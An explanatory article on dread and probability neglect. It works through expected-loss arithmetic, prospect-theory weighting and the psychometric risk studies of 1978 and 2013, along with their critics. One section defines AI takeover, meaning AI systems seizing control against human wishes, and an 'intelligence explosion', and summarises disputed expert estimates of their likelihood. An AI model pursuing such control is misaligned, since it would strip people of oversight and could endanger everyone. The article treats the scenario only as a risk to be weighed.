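# Dread and probability neglect in public responses to unlikely catastrophes

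## What would a proportionate response to a rare catastrophe look like?

Dread and probability neglect are two patterns in how people respond to unlikely catastrophes. Dread is a gut-level fear that attaches to some activities, technologies and events much more than to others that do as much harm or more. Probability neglect means responding to how bad an outcome would be while giving little or no weight to how likely it is. Psychologists study dread by asking people to rate long lists of hazards, and probability neglect through experiments that vary the odds of a harm but not the harm itself. A separate line of research, much of it by economists, examines people who seem to respond too little, such as uninsured households in flood and earthquake zones.

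Judging whether any of these responses is too large or too small requires a standard, and the usual one is a short calculation from the economics of risk.

### Expected loss

Probability is the chance that an event happens within a stated period, usually a year. Severity is the size of the harm if it happens. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss, the average harm per period to someone who faced the same risk over many periods.

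If a flood would do $200,000 of damage to a house and has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $2,000 a year. The owner loses either nothing or $200,000 in any single year, but among 1,000 such houses scattered across the country, about ten would flood in a typical year, at a total cost of $2 million, or $2,000 a house. If the chance is 0.1% a year, the expected loss is $200. An owner who would pay up to $2,000 a year to eliminate the larger risk should therefore pay only about $200 to eliminate the smaller one.

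Anyone comparing two risks has to state both over the same period. A 1% chance each year adds up to about 26% over a 30-year mortgage, and a 0.1% chance each year adds up to about 3%.

The tenfold drop is a better test of proportion than the dollar figure. How much an owner would pay depends on wealth, nerves and what the house means to the family, so an outsider cannot easily call any one figure wrong. But these factors raise or lower both payments together, leaving the ratio between them roughly unchanged. The ratio also holds when people disagree about how to value the harm. Any dollar value for the destruction of a city would be controversial, but removing a 1% chance of it is worth about ten times as much as removing a 0.1% chance, whatever that value is.

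### Why a cautious household pays more than the expected loss

A risk-neutral buyer, who cares only about average outcomes, would never pay more than the expected loss for insurance. In an example from the teaching chapter *Insurance*, a $1,000,000 house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down, and an insurer offers full cover for $1,100. The expected loss, which is also the actuarially fair price, is $1,000, so the risk-neutral buyer declines.

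Many people would take that policy, with good reason. Kenneth Arrow, an American economist, set out the reasoning in a 1963 article on medical care in the *American Economic Review*. He assumed that people choose whatever gives them the highest expected utility, an idea he traced to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. Utility is a number for how well off a person is at a given level of income or wealth, and expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. He also assumed that people are normally risk-averse, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. A risk-averse person offered either a gamble or its average value for certain will therefore take the certain amount. Such a person will always buy fairly priced cover, and will still buy it if it costs somewhat more.

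Economics teachers often set utility equal to the square root of what a person has to spend. Bakija, in *Why Is Insurance Good*, does this for someone with an even chance of ending up with $10,000 or $90,000. The two utilities are 100 and 300, so expected utility is 200, which is also the utility of a certain $40,000. The average outcome is $50,000, so the risk alone costs this person the equivalent of $10,000.

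The same function can be applied to the flood. Suppose a household owns $250,000, of which $200,000 is the house. Its utility is 500 if nothing happens and about 224 if the house is lost. With a 1% chance of flood, its expected utility is about 497.2. Paying the fair premium of $2,000 would leave it with $248,000 for certain and a utility of about 498.0, so it buys the insurance, and it would pay up to about $2,756. With a 0.1% chance of flood, it would pay at most about $276. Both maximum premiums are more than a third above the expected loss, but the first is still almost exactly ten times the second. Risk aversion of this kind can therefore explain why people pay more than the expected loss, but not why their payment would hardly change when the probability falls tenfold.

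Real premiums are higher than the fair price because insurers have to cover their running expenses and the capital they tie up. Arrow showed that when an insurer adds a fixed percentage on top, the buyer does best with a deductible, paying for small losses and insuring everything beyond a set amount. A proportionate household therefore insures against ruin first. Arrow also assumed that one person's losses are largely independent of another's, and named epidemics as an exception. Floods and earthquakes are exceptions too, because they strike whole districts at once, and insurers charge for the money they must hold ready for such a year. So a household that turns down very expensive earthquake cover may be responding proportionately, and its refusal can't be judged without knowing the price.

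### How people weight small probabilities

Expected utility describes a consistent chooser. Actual choices depart from it in regular ways, and the best-known account of those departures is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In prospect theory each outcome counts according to a decision weight instead of its probability, and probability weighting is the rule that turns a stated probability into that weight. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, proposed this rule for losses:

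w(p) = p^δ / [p^δ + (1 − p)^δ]^(1/δ)

Here p is the stated probability and δ (delta) sets how far the weights differ from the probabilities. At δ = 1, the weight equals the probability. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate of δ was 0.69 for losses and 0.61 for gains, where the rule has the same form.

At a probability of 1%, the top of the fraction is 0.01 to the power 0.69, or about 0.042. The sum in the brackets is about 1.035, and raising it to the power 1/0.69 gives about 1.051. Dividing 0.042 by 1.051 gives a weight of about 0.04. A 1% chance of loss therefore counts in the decision roughly as much as a 4% chance would for someone who weighted probabilities at their actual values. The weight measures how much a chance counts in the decision, so someone who knows the chance is 1% can give it a weight of 0.04 without misjudging the probability.

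These estimates came from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each attended three one-hour sessions for a flat fee of $25. On a computer, they chose between a gamble and each of a series of sure gains or losses. Tversky and Kahneman used the point where a student switched to work out the sure amount that the gamble was worth to that student. For a 1% chance of losing $400, where the expected loss is $4, the median answer was a sure loss of $14. For a 1% chance of losing $200, where the expected loss is $2, it was only $3, so the overweighting varied considerably even at the same probability. Most of the students preferred the sure loss when the chance of a larger one was small, but three of the 25 mostly preferred to gamble.

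Tversky and Kahneman found that the formula fits reasonably well for probabilities between 5% and 95%, but most catastrophes fall below that range. At 0.1%, the formula gives a weight of about 0.0084, around a fifth of the weight at 1%, whereas a proportionate response would call for a tenth. But they did not trust the curve near its ends, and wrote that very small probabilities can be "either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether."

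Researchers have documented both alarm at unlikely harms and dismissal of them. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) argue in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that people may value removing a dreadful risk almost as much as removing a version of it that is 20 times as likely. They base this claim on experiments involving electric shocks and cancer risks. Studies of flood and earthquake insurance find that some people treat any probability below a certain level, their threshold of concern, as zero.

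Overreacting to a small risk and ignoring it can both do harm. A homeowner who reacts to a 0.1% flood risk as if it were 1% may pay $2,000 a year for protection against an expected loss of $200. Alarm can also lead people into greater danger. In Sunstein and Zeckhauser's example, travellers put off by airport security drive instead of flying. A homeowner who treats a 1% flood risk as zero saves the premium every year but has a 1% chance each year of losing four-fifths of the household's wealth.

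### Likelihood, worry, priority and action

So far "response" has meant what a person would pay. Surveys and experiments also measure four other things under that name, which are easily confused. Perceived likelihood is how probable a person thinks an event is. Worry is how much the thought of it troubles them. Issue priority is how high they rank it among all the problems facing them or their country. Action is what they do about it, such as buying insurance, moving house, changing their vote or cancelling a trip.

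How likely people think a catastrophe is, how much they fear it, how high they rank it among public problems and how they act can differ widely. A nervous airline passenger may know that a crash is extremely unlikely but still grip the armrest from the moment the doors close. If a pollster asked her for the country's most pressing problems, she would mention rents and hospitals, not air safety. She also keeps flying several times a year. A researcher would call her response excessive after measuring only her worry, but would find no response in her bookings.

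Sunstein and Zeckhauser report that when people discuss an unlikely risk, their concern rises even if the discussion consists mostly of trustworthy assurances that the chance of harm is minute. They suggest that talking about the risk helps people picture it. People's choices can also differ from what their estimates of likelihood would suggest. *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, a 2009 journal article, deals with people who overestimate the chance of a rare event when asked to judge it but give it too little weight when they choose.

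The expected-loss standard does not apply equally to action, perceived likelihood, worry and priority. It fits action best, because the cost of an action can be compared with the harm it prevents. Perceived likelihood should instead be compared with actual frequency, at least for events that happen often enough to measure. There is no correct amount of worry for a given risk. Priority depends on what else people have to deal with. A family may rank flooding low because it underestimates the risk, or because it has a more urgent problem, such as paying the rent.

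### AI takeover and capability jumps

An AI takeover is a scenario in which AI systems gain control over human affairs against human wishes and, in some versions, kill everyone. It has never happened, so there are no past cases from which to estimate its probability, as there are for floods and plane crashes. Much of the literature calls it "loss of control", a phrase that, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), typically refers to takeover by capable AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones. A capability jump is a large, rapid rise in what AI systems can do. In the extreme case, an "intelligence explosion", AI systems that do AI research make years of advances in months or less (Chan, Winter and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026).

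Experts disagree about how likely a loss of control over AI or a sudden jump in its capabilities is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some experts find loss of control implausible, while others think it could lead to human extinction. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) summarises, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion is possible, but they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. Scarce computing power or tasks that are hard to automate could still hold it back. *Why They Disagree* (2025) collects sceptical arguments, including that people will build advanced AI gradually and add safeguards at each stage, which would make a sudden takeover unlikely.

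An expected loss can be calculated even when the probability is disputed. If the owner of the $200,000 house thinks a 1% chance of flood and a 0.1% chance are equally likely to be correct, the probability to use is their average, 0.55%, which gives an expected loss of $1,100. Uncertainty about the probability does not justify treating it as zero or acting only on the worst estimate. The calculation is harder for AI takeover because experts disagree about which estimates to include in the average.

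## Which hazards do people dread, and how was this measured?

Under the expected-loss standard, two activities that kill the same number of people each year and bring the same benefits deserve the same effort to make them safer. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much accidental death a society tolerates in exchange for the benefits of a technology. He used the method of revealed preferences, inferring this from accident records and economic data without questioning anyone. He assumed that society arrives at acceptable balances of benefit and harm through trial, error and correction, and that these data would reflect them.

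### Starr's inference from accident records

Starr estimated the risk of death and the dollar benefit for several activities. He then plotted risk against benefit separately for voluntary activities, such as skiing, and involuntary ones, such as the use of electric power. From the gap between the two curves, he concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones for the same benefit. He also suggested that acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He suggested, too, that people judge other risks by comparing them with the risk of dying from disease.

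In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) noted that other writers often quoted these results without Starr's caveats. They refitted the curves to his data. The involuntary curve was based on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so he placed that point arbitrarily. When Otway and Cohen left it out, involuntary risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit, while voluntary risk rose with the power of 1.8. Curves with such different slopes cross, so no single ratio describes the difference between voluntary and involuntary risk.

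The benefit figures were also uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating what the economy would lose without it. Otway and Cohen pointed out that an estimate based on the utilities' own output would be $100 at most. They still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid exposure have an important effect on which risks people accept, but they doubted that these data could be used to measure its size.

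Accident records also show how dangerous an activity was, not how dangerous people believed it to be. A commuter may think that driving is safer than it is, or she may have no bus to take. Either way, her trips are counted as acceptance of the actual risk. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, say that doubts about the many assumptions in Starr's method led them and their colleagues to ask people directly.

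### The 1978 questionnaire

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues published the results in 1978 as *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* Their article became the model for the psychometric paradigm, in which researchers ask people to rate many hazards on many scales and then look for the few dimensions behind the ratings. A hazard here is any activity, technology or event that can cause harm. The 76 respondents came from the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, and included some members' husbands. Fischhoff and colleagues called them "a generally liberal, environmentally minded group", so their averages can't be taken as those of the American public.

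The list had 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, pesticides, handguns, smoking, surgery, commercial aviation, bicycles, power mowers, food colouring and skiing. Fox-Glassman and Weber later repeated the study with nearly the same instructions, and *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016) describes each task in detail.

One group of respondents judged only risk and another judged only benefit. The risk group considered the chance of dying from each item, including deaths that are easy to overlook. For electricity, they were to count deaths among coal miners as well as electrocutions. They ranked the 30 items, gave the least risky a score of 10, and scored the rest in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as risky, with no upper limit. The benefit group used the same method to score benefits, including jobs, money, enjoyment and health, and was told to ignore the risks.

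Both groups then said whether the present risk of each item was too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be. Anyone who answered "too high" also said how many times safer the item would have to be. Dividing the perceived risk by that number gives the acceptable risk. In the later repetition, for example, the risk group scored motor vehicles at 50 and wanted them about 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable risk was about 6.3.

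Finally, everyone rated all 30 items on nine seven-point scales:

| Scale | A rating of 1 means | A rating of 7 means |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | People take on the risk voluntarily | They take it on involuntarily |
| Immediacy | Death or injury is immediate | It comes later |
| Knowledge among those exposed | They know the risk precisely | They do not know it |
| Scientific knowledge | Science knows the risk precisely | Science does not know it |
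| Control | Skill or diligence cannot prevent harm | Skill or diligence can prevent it |
| Newness | The risk is new | It is old and familiar |
| Chronic or catastrophic | It kills people one at a time | It kills large numbers at once |
| Common or dread | People can think about it fairly calmly | They dread it at a gut level |
| Severity | A mishap is certain not to be fatal | A mishap is certain to be fatal |

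None of the nine scales measures how probable a mishap is. The severity scale comes closest, but it measures how likely a mishap is to be fatal once it has happened. A hazard can therefore score at the frightening end of every scale even if it is extremely improbable.

In the 1978 study, half of the judgments were that an item should be safer, 40% were that its risk was acceptable, and 10% were that it could be riskier. Perceived risk and perceived benefit were barely related. Acceptable risk rose with benefit, but only weakly. The correlation, which is 0 when two measures are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly, was 0.42 for respondents who had judged risk and 0.31 for those who had judged benefit. These results support Starr's claim that acceptable risk rises with benefit, but not a relationship as exact as a cube law.

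Perceived risk rose with dread and with the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal, with correlations of about 0.65 for both. Its correlation with voluntariness, which Starr had singled out, was only 0.08. This doesn't refute Starr, who was writing about how much risk people will accept rather than how risky they think an activity is. Slovic and his co-authors concluded from this and later surveys that voluntariness is only one influence on acceptance, alongside familiarity, control, catastrophic potential, the level of knowledge and how fairly risks and benefits are shared.

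### From nine scales to two dimensions

Many of the nine scales overlap. For instance, hazards that people take on voluntarily also tend to get high ratings for control and familiarity. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding such overlaps and replacing many scales with a few. The invented ratings below show how it works with four hazards and four scales. On every scale, a higher number means more of the quality in the heading.

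| Invented example | Uncontrollable | Kills many at once | New | Poorly understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepladders | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Large dams | 6 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| A novel food additive | 1 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| An engineered virus | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

The ratings for "uncontrollable" and "kills many at once" rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.92. So do those for "new" and "poorly understood". But the ratings for control are almost unrelated to those for newness. Dams and the virus are both hard to control, for example, but only the virus is new. The four columns can therefore be reduced to two. Averaging the two columns on the left gives stepladders 1.5, dams 6.5, the additive 1.5 and the virus 6.5. Averaging the two on the right gives 1.5, 1.5, 6.5 and 6.5. These two averages keep about 96% of the variance, the total amount by which the hazards differ across the four scales.

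In real ratings the groups of scales are less tidy, so a computer calculates the weighted average of all the scales that captures the most variance. It then calculates another, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variance. Each of these weighted averages is a factor, and the correlation between a scale and a factor is the scale's loading. In the example, "uncontrollable" has a loading of 0.98 on the factor made from the left-hand columns and zero on the other. Researchers choose a name for each factor based on which scales load on it.

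In the 1978 data, two factors accounted for 80% of the variance in the average ratings. The larger (59%), which Fischhoff and colleagues called "technological risk", mainly separated old, familiar, well-understood hazards from new, involuntary, poorly understood ones. The smaller (21%), which they called "severity", mainly reflected how likely a mishap was to be fatal. The names that lasted, "unknown risk" and "dread risk", came from later studies. People rate hazards high in unknown risk as new, unobservable, poorly understood and delayed in their effects, and those high in dread risk as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and frightening at a gut level.

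### Nuclear power, cars and handguns

The same researchers soon expanded on this narrow sample of thirty items and one civic organisation. In 1978 and 1979 they had 175 people rate 90 hazards, from hair dyes to nuclear power plants, on 18 characteristics. Slovic and his co-authors report that the same two dimensions appeared with large and varied sets of hazards, among both lay people and experts. Several studies also produced a third factor, the number of people exposed.

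The best-known picture of the result is a map of 81 hazards in Slovic's *Perception of Risk*, published in *Science* in 1987. Dread risk increases from left to right and unknown risk from bottom to top. Nuclear reactor accidents are in the upper right, among the most dreaded hazards and on the less understood side. Car accidents and handguns are in the lower half because people regard their dangers as old and well understood. They are slightly right of centre, so they are dreaded much less than nuclear reactor accidents.

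In Fox-Glassman and Weber's figures from 2013, nuclear power averaged 5.3 on the seven-point dread scale, handguns 4.4 and motor vehicles 2.6. Motor vehicles kill and injure far more people every year than nuclear power does. Respondents gave motor vehicles 4.4 for control and nuclear power 2.2, which suggests that many drivers trust their own skill to keep them safe and see no equivalent protection against a reactor accident.

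Few people dread medical X-rays, which carry similar risks to nuclear power, so radiation alone does not explain the fear of nuclear power. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, suggest that the difference may come from the association with nuclear weapons, which leads people to see power stations too as uncontrollable, lethal and potentially catastrophic. They did not test this explanation.

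Slovic and his co-authors found that the higher a hazard scored on dread risk, the riskier lay people thought it was, the more they wanted its risk reduced, and the stricter the regulation they wanted. Dread risk predicted these attitudes better than unknown risk did. These ratings don't show how high people would rank a hazard among the country's problems, because respondents rated each hazard separately and could ask for strict rules on nuclear power without giving up anything else they cared about.

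Dread and perceived risk are also associated with partly different characteristics of a hazard. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, reanalysed the 90-hazard survey, leaving out six items such as terrorism and warfare, to examine which characteristics went with high average ratings of each. Threats to future generations raised both dread and perceived risk. The number of deaths that respondents expected in an average year clearly raised perceived risk but had almost no connection with dread. This suggests that a safety programme could save many lives without making a technology less frightening.

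Gregory and Mendelsohn write that expected deaths do not explain dread "at all", but one of their own checks did find a connection. When they reduced the seven-point ratings to low, middle and high, and grouped the death estimates in the same way, expected deaths had a modest connection with dread, though a much weaker one than with perceived risk. They also found that people gave lower risk ratings to things they enjoyed or thought economically useful. People may therefore already subtract some of the benefit when they rate risk, even when researchers ask about the two separately.

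### Where lay people and experts disagreed

In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared three lay groups with a group of professional risk assessors, using the same 30 items as in 1978. The lay groups were League of Women Voters members, college students, and members of the Active Club, an association of business and professional people. All three put motor vehicles, motorcycles and handguns among the riskiest items, and home appliances, vaccinations and power mowers among the safest. But the League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item, while the Active Club ranked it eighth.

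Slovic's *Science* article reports that the experts ranked nuclear power 20th. They ranked X-rays seventh, while the League members ranked them 22nd. The experts also judged swimming, surgery and electric power to be riskier than lay people did, and police work and mountain climbing to be much less risky.

To find out why, Slovic and his co-authors collected the best available estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the items. The experts' risk scores followed these estimates so closely that the experts seem to have treated "risk" as another word for yearly deaths. Lay people's scores followed them only moderately. Yet when lay people are asked to estimate yearly deaths, their figures are somewhat like the technical ones, so ignorance of the death toll cannot fully explain the disagreement. Part of the disagreement is about what "risk" should cover, because lay people also considered the potential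 for catastrophe and threats to future generations.

For nuclear power, the potential for catastrophe accounted for most of the difference. The researchers asked lay respondents how many more deaths than usual each hazard would cause in a disastrous year. Almost 40% expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people in such a year, and more than a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The Reactor Safety Study, the US government's main assessment at the time, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. It put the odds against such an accident at any of 100 reactors in the next year at about 2 million to 1.

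The government's figures for "prompt" deaths leave out later cancers, and an official review concluded in 1978 that the study had understated its uncertainty. Even so, the gap is very large, and it concerns likelihood as well as severity. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic and colleagues report that opponents of nuclear power expected a serious reactor accident within their lifetimes, with hundreds of thousands or even millions of deaths. Anyone who believes that and is afraid is not ignoring probability. Her fear may be in proportion to her estimate, though the estimate may be wrong. A high dread rating is therefore evidence of probability neglect only if the researchers also know how likely the respondent thinks the event is.

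### The study repeated in 2013

Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 study in August 2013. By then Americans had lived through the arrival of 24-hour television news, the Chernobyl accident and the attacks of September 2001. They recruited 83 people across the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and paid each $3 for about 90 minutes' work. They dropped eight who had clearly not read the instructions. Of the remaining 75, 33 judged risk and 42 judged benefit. The sample was more varied than the League of Women Voters, but it also leaned left, with 52% Democrats and 16% Republicans.

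The order of the 30 items had hardly changed. The 1978 and 2013 rankings had a correlation of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. Handguns now had the highest perceived risk, at 77, followed by nuclear power at 64. Nuclear power still had the highest dread rating, but it ranked only tenth on unknown risk, where it had also been extreme in 1978. Commercial aviation had become less dreaded, though it still ranked second on dread. Vaccinations had moved up on both dimensions. Because the samples were small, Fox-Glassman and Weber treat such changes as rough indications only.

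The level of risk people would accept had changed more. In 2013, only 26% of the judgments were that an item should be safer, about half the share in 1978. Acceptable risk was no longer linked to benefit, and respondents no longer tended to want the riskiest items made safer by the largest factor. Handguns were at the top for perceived risk, yet on average respondents considered their present risk about acceptable. Part of the change may be because many of the hazards had become less deadly since the 1970s, and part may be due to differences between the two samples.

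The nine scales again reduced to two factors, which together accounted for 84% of the variance. But the balance between them had shifted, and so had the scales that went with each:

| High end of the scale | Loading on unknown risk, 1978 | Loading on unknown risk, 2013 | Loading on dread risk, 1978 | Loading on dread risk, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| Delayed | 0.70 | 0.83 | −0.45 | −0.18 |
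| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.39 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.88 | 0.85 | −0.28 | −0.10 |
| Controllable | −0.83 | −0.34 | −0.24 | −0.88 |
| Old and familiar | −0.87 | −0.88 | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Catastrophic | 0.62 | −0.18 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Fatal | 0.11 | −0.70 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| **Share of variance** | **59%** | **47%** | **21%** | **37%** |

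A minus sign means that a scale runs opposite to the factor, so the −0.88 for control in 2013 means that the less controllable a hazard seemed, the higher it scored on dread risk. In 1978, control and voluntariness belonged almost entirely to the unknown risk factor. By 2013, lack of control was one of the main components of dread risk, along with the catastrophic and dread scales. Involuntariness and fatality contributed somewhat less.

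Fox-Glassman and Weber conclude that dread has more influence now than it did in 1978, and they suggest that round-the-clock news may have contributed. But part of the shift depends on where the axes are, and an analyst can turn both together without moving any hazard relative to the others. Turning the 1978 axes by 30 degrees raises dread's share of the variance from 21% to about 31%, lowers that of unknown risk to about 48%, and gives control a loading of −0.62 on dread. The 1978 results then look much more like those of 2013, and most of the rise in dread's share disappears. The link between dread and lack of control also dates back to at least 1985, by which time Slovic and his co-authors had found that uncontrollable and involuntary hazards scored high on dread risk.

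The average dread rating for these 30 hazards barely changed, from 2.85 in 1978 to 2.84 in 2013. A larger share of variance means that the characteristics grouped under dread accounted for more of the differences between hazards, which can happen without any increase in fear.

Fox-Glassman and Weber also checked how well the two dimensions predicted the risk scores respondents had given at the start. Together, the dimensions accounted for about 60% of the differences in perceived risk among the 30 items. Hazards high on dread risk got higher scores, as in earlier studies, while hazards high on unknown risk got lower scores. For example, respondents considered the dangers of handguns and smoking well known, and rated both much riskier than food colouring, whose dangers they considered more obscure.

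## How much of people's sense of risk do dread and novelty explain?

Fox-Glassman and Weber found that dread risk and unknown risk accounted for about 60% of the variance in average perceived risk across 30 hazards. Because this figure is based on averages, it helps explain why Americans as a whole rate handguns as riskier than bicycles, but not why one American thinks handguns are much riskier than her neighbour does.

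The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg wrote in *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* (1996) that the high figures were "really mostly a function of aggregation", meaning that ratings were averaged over respondents. Reviewing the field in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002), he put the explained variance among individuals at about 20%, not 60% or more. He also argued that novelty has little influence and that dread is probably a result of perceived risk, not a cause of it.

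### What averaging does to the ratings

In this invented example, four people rate three hazards on seven-point scales. Each cell shows the dread rating, then the risk rating.

| Respondent | Bicycles | Pesticides | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 3, 5 | 7, 5 |
| B | 1, 3 | 5, 3 | 7, 7 |
| C | 3, 1 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| D | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 5, 7 |
| **Average** | **2, 2** | **4, 4** | **6, 6** |

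In the bottom row, dread and risk match exactly, so dread explains 100% of the variance in average risk. In the nuclear power column, A and B both rate their dread at 7, but one rates the risk at 5 and the other at 7. C and D both rate their dread at 5, and their risk ratings are also 5 and 7. Knowing how much someone dreads nuclear power therefore doesn't help predict how risky they think it is. The same is true of the other two columns, so dread explains none of the differences between people's risk ratings.

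If we analyze each person's row separately, dread explains all of the variance in the risk ratings of C and D, and 57% of it for A and B. Averaging cancels out individual quirks, such as A's rather low risk rating for nuclear power, and leaves only the pattern the four people share.

Real ratings show a similar pattern. *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions* (Willis, DeKay and colleagues, 2005) describes a 1986 reanalysis by Slovic and his co-authors of their own data. The correlation between dread and perceived risk was 0.68 for average ratings, but when they calculated it across respondents, separately for each of 30 hazards, it averaged only 0.19. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained, so these figures correspond to about 46% and 4%.

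An average rating can also hide strong disagreement. Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1996), in *Integrating sociological and psychological approaches to public perceptions of environmental risks*, had 131 residents of Norwich, England, rate 13 risks on nine characteristics. Accidents in the home averaged 3.0, the midpoint of the five-point scale for involuntariness, although 41 people rated the risk as voluntary (1 or 2) and 38 rated it as involuntary (4 or 5).

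### Explained variance among individuals

Marris and colleagues used all nine characteristics together to predict what each person thought of each risk, for five meanings of "risk" that included overall riskiness, yearly deaths and unacceptability. The characteristics explained between 14% and 50% of the variance, except for war, where the fit was worse. They explained the most variance in how unacceptable people found ozone depletion.

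For most of the 13 risks in this test, people who dreaded the risk more than others did also tended to rate it as riskier. Harm to future generations was at least as good a predictor. Other relationships largely disappeared. The average ratings for unfairness and unacceptability had a correlation of 0.78, but among individuals the two were reliably related for only four risks.

The scale for how little the people exposed know about a risk did even worse. Average ratings on it were strongly related to the average number of injuries people expected, but individuals' ratings were not related to the injuries they expected for any of the 13 risks. Focus group discussions suggested that the same rating could express different views. Participants said that what you don't know about doesn't worry you, but also that they wanted more knowledge to have more control, and that governments and companies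 were hiding the facts.

Other studies of individuals have produced figures in the same range. Willis and colleagues report that four characteristics explained an average of 29% of the variance in Gardner and Gould's study in two American states, ranging from 14% for nuclear weapons to 46% for handguns. Sjöberg's 1996 analysis averaged 22% across 36 hazards. Marris and colleagues summarise a German study of 408 people in which the figure was between 21% and 57%. Sjöberg's 20% is towards the low end, but most of these results support his claim that the larger part of the variance remains unexplained.

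Dread can be important even when the figure is low, because there is little difference to explain when people largely agree. At least 85% of the Norwich respondents, for example, gave nuclear power a 3, 4 or 5 for riskiness. If everyone thought reactors were very risky because everyone dreaded them, the correlation between dread and perceived risk across people would be close to zero.

### Comparing hazards and comparing people

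Willis and colleagues noticed that critics had usually both stopped averaging and switched from comparing hazards to comparing people. To separate the effects of these two changes, Willis and colleagues asked 30 people in Pennsylvania to rate 34 environmental hazards, such as acid rain and ski resorts, on 17 characteristics. They then analysed the same ratings in four ways. The table shows how much of the variance in overall risk each analysis explained.

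| | Using averages | Without averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Why some hazards seem riskier than others | 81% | 62% |
| Why some people see more risk than others | 66% | 48% |

Asking a different question and no longer using averages each lower the figure by 14 to 19 percentage points, so each accounts for about half of the drop from 81% to 48%.

These figures are probably somewhat too high. With three factors and only 30 people, chance alone would produce an explained variance of about 10%. The 62% is also an average of separate analyses in which each person had their own set of factors. When the researchers applied one common set to everyone's ratings of ecological risk, the explained variance fell from 67% to 46%. The three factors were ecological impacts, aesthetic impacts and scientific understanding, so the study is more a test of the method of analysis than of dread.

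Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007) ran the same comparison in Santiago, Chile, with more traditional hazards and scales. In *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, they report that both changes again reduced the explained variance, by similar amounts. Willis and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of Chilean ratings of 54 hazards, in which the typical correlation between two scales fell from 0.32 to 0.15 without averaging. By contrast, *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) concludes that the paradigm's usual factors explain differences between individuals better than researchers had thought.

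In *A New Look at the Psychometric Paradigm of Perception of Hazards*, Siegrist, Keller and Kiers (2005) analysed a Swiss postal survey in which people judged 26 hazards on nine characteristics. Researchers usually average such judgements over respondents first, because ordinary factor analysis needs a two-dimensional table of hazards and characteristics. Siegrist and colleagues instead used three-way component analysis, which keeps respondents as a third dimension and can therefore detect groups of people who organise the same hazards differently. They found such differences, which were related to how much people trusted others in general.

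These tests support a narrower version of Sjöberg's objection. Dread and novelty describe well how a population ranks hazards, and reasonably well how a typical person ranks them. They are much worse at explaining why two people disagree about the same hazard.

### Does novelty matter, and does the dread scale measure fear?

Sjöberg's doubts about novelty have good support. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that hazards high on unknown risk got lower risk scores. In two studies by Willis and colleagues, greater scientific understanding was associated with higher perceived overall risk in one and lower in the other. They report that Slovic and his co-authors also had mixed results in 1985: greater knowledge was weakly associated with higher perceived risk in two studies and with lower perceived risk in a third. In Norwich, people who thought scientists knew little about a risk were no more likely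 to call it risky. These analyses estimate the effect of novelty or ignorance across all kinds of hazards, though, so they don't show whether novelty adds to the alarm about a hazard that people already dread.

Sjöberg argues in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006) that the dread scale does not measure emotion properly. The 1978 questionnaire asked whether *people* dread a hazard at a gut level, so a calm respondent could give a high rating because she believed that others were afraid. Dread ratings also closely follow judgments of severity. In the Norwich averages, dread correlated at 0.90 with the likelihood that the harm would be fatal.

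Griffiths (2015), in *Judging dread*, tested whether dread risk reflects emotion, using 1,838 respondents from 28 countries. Some answered neutrally worded questions about dread risk, and others answered emotionally worded versions. Negative feeling did not change how severe people thought the consequences would be. It mainly affected answers about personal control and choice, which mattered much less to the overall judgment. Griffiths concludes that dread risk is mainly an unemotional measure of severity. Wording is a fairly weak way to arouse fear, so a stronger method might have had more effect. Still, a high score on dread risk may only mean that someone thinks a hazard would kill many people, so it cannot replace a direct question about worry.

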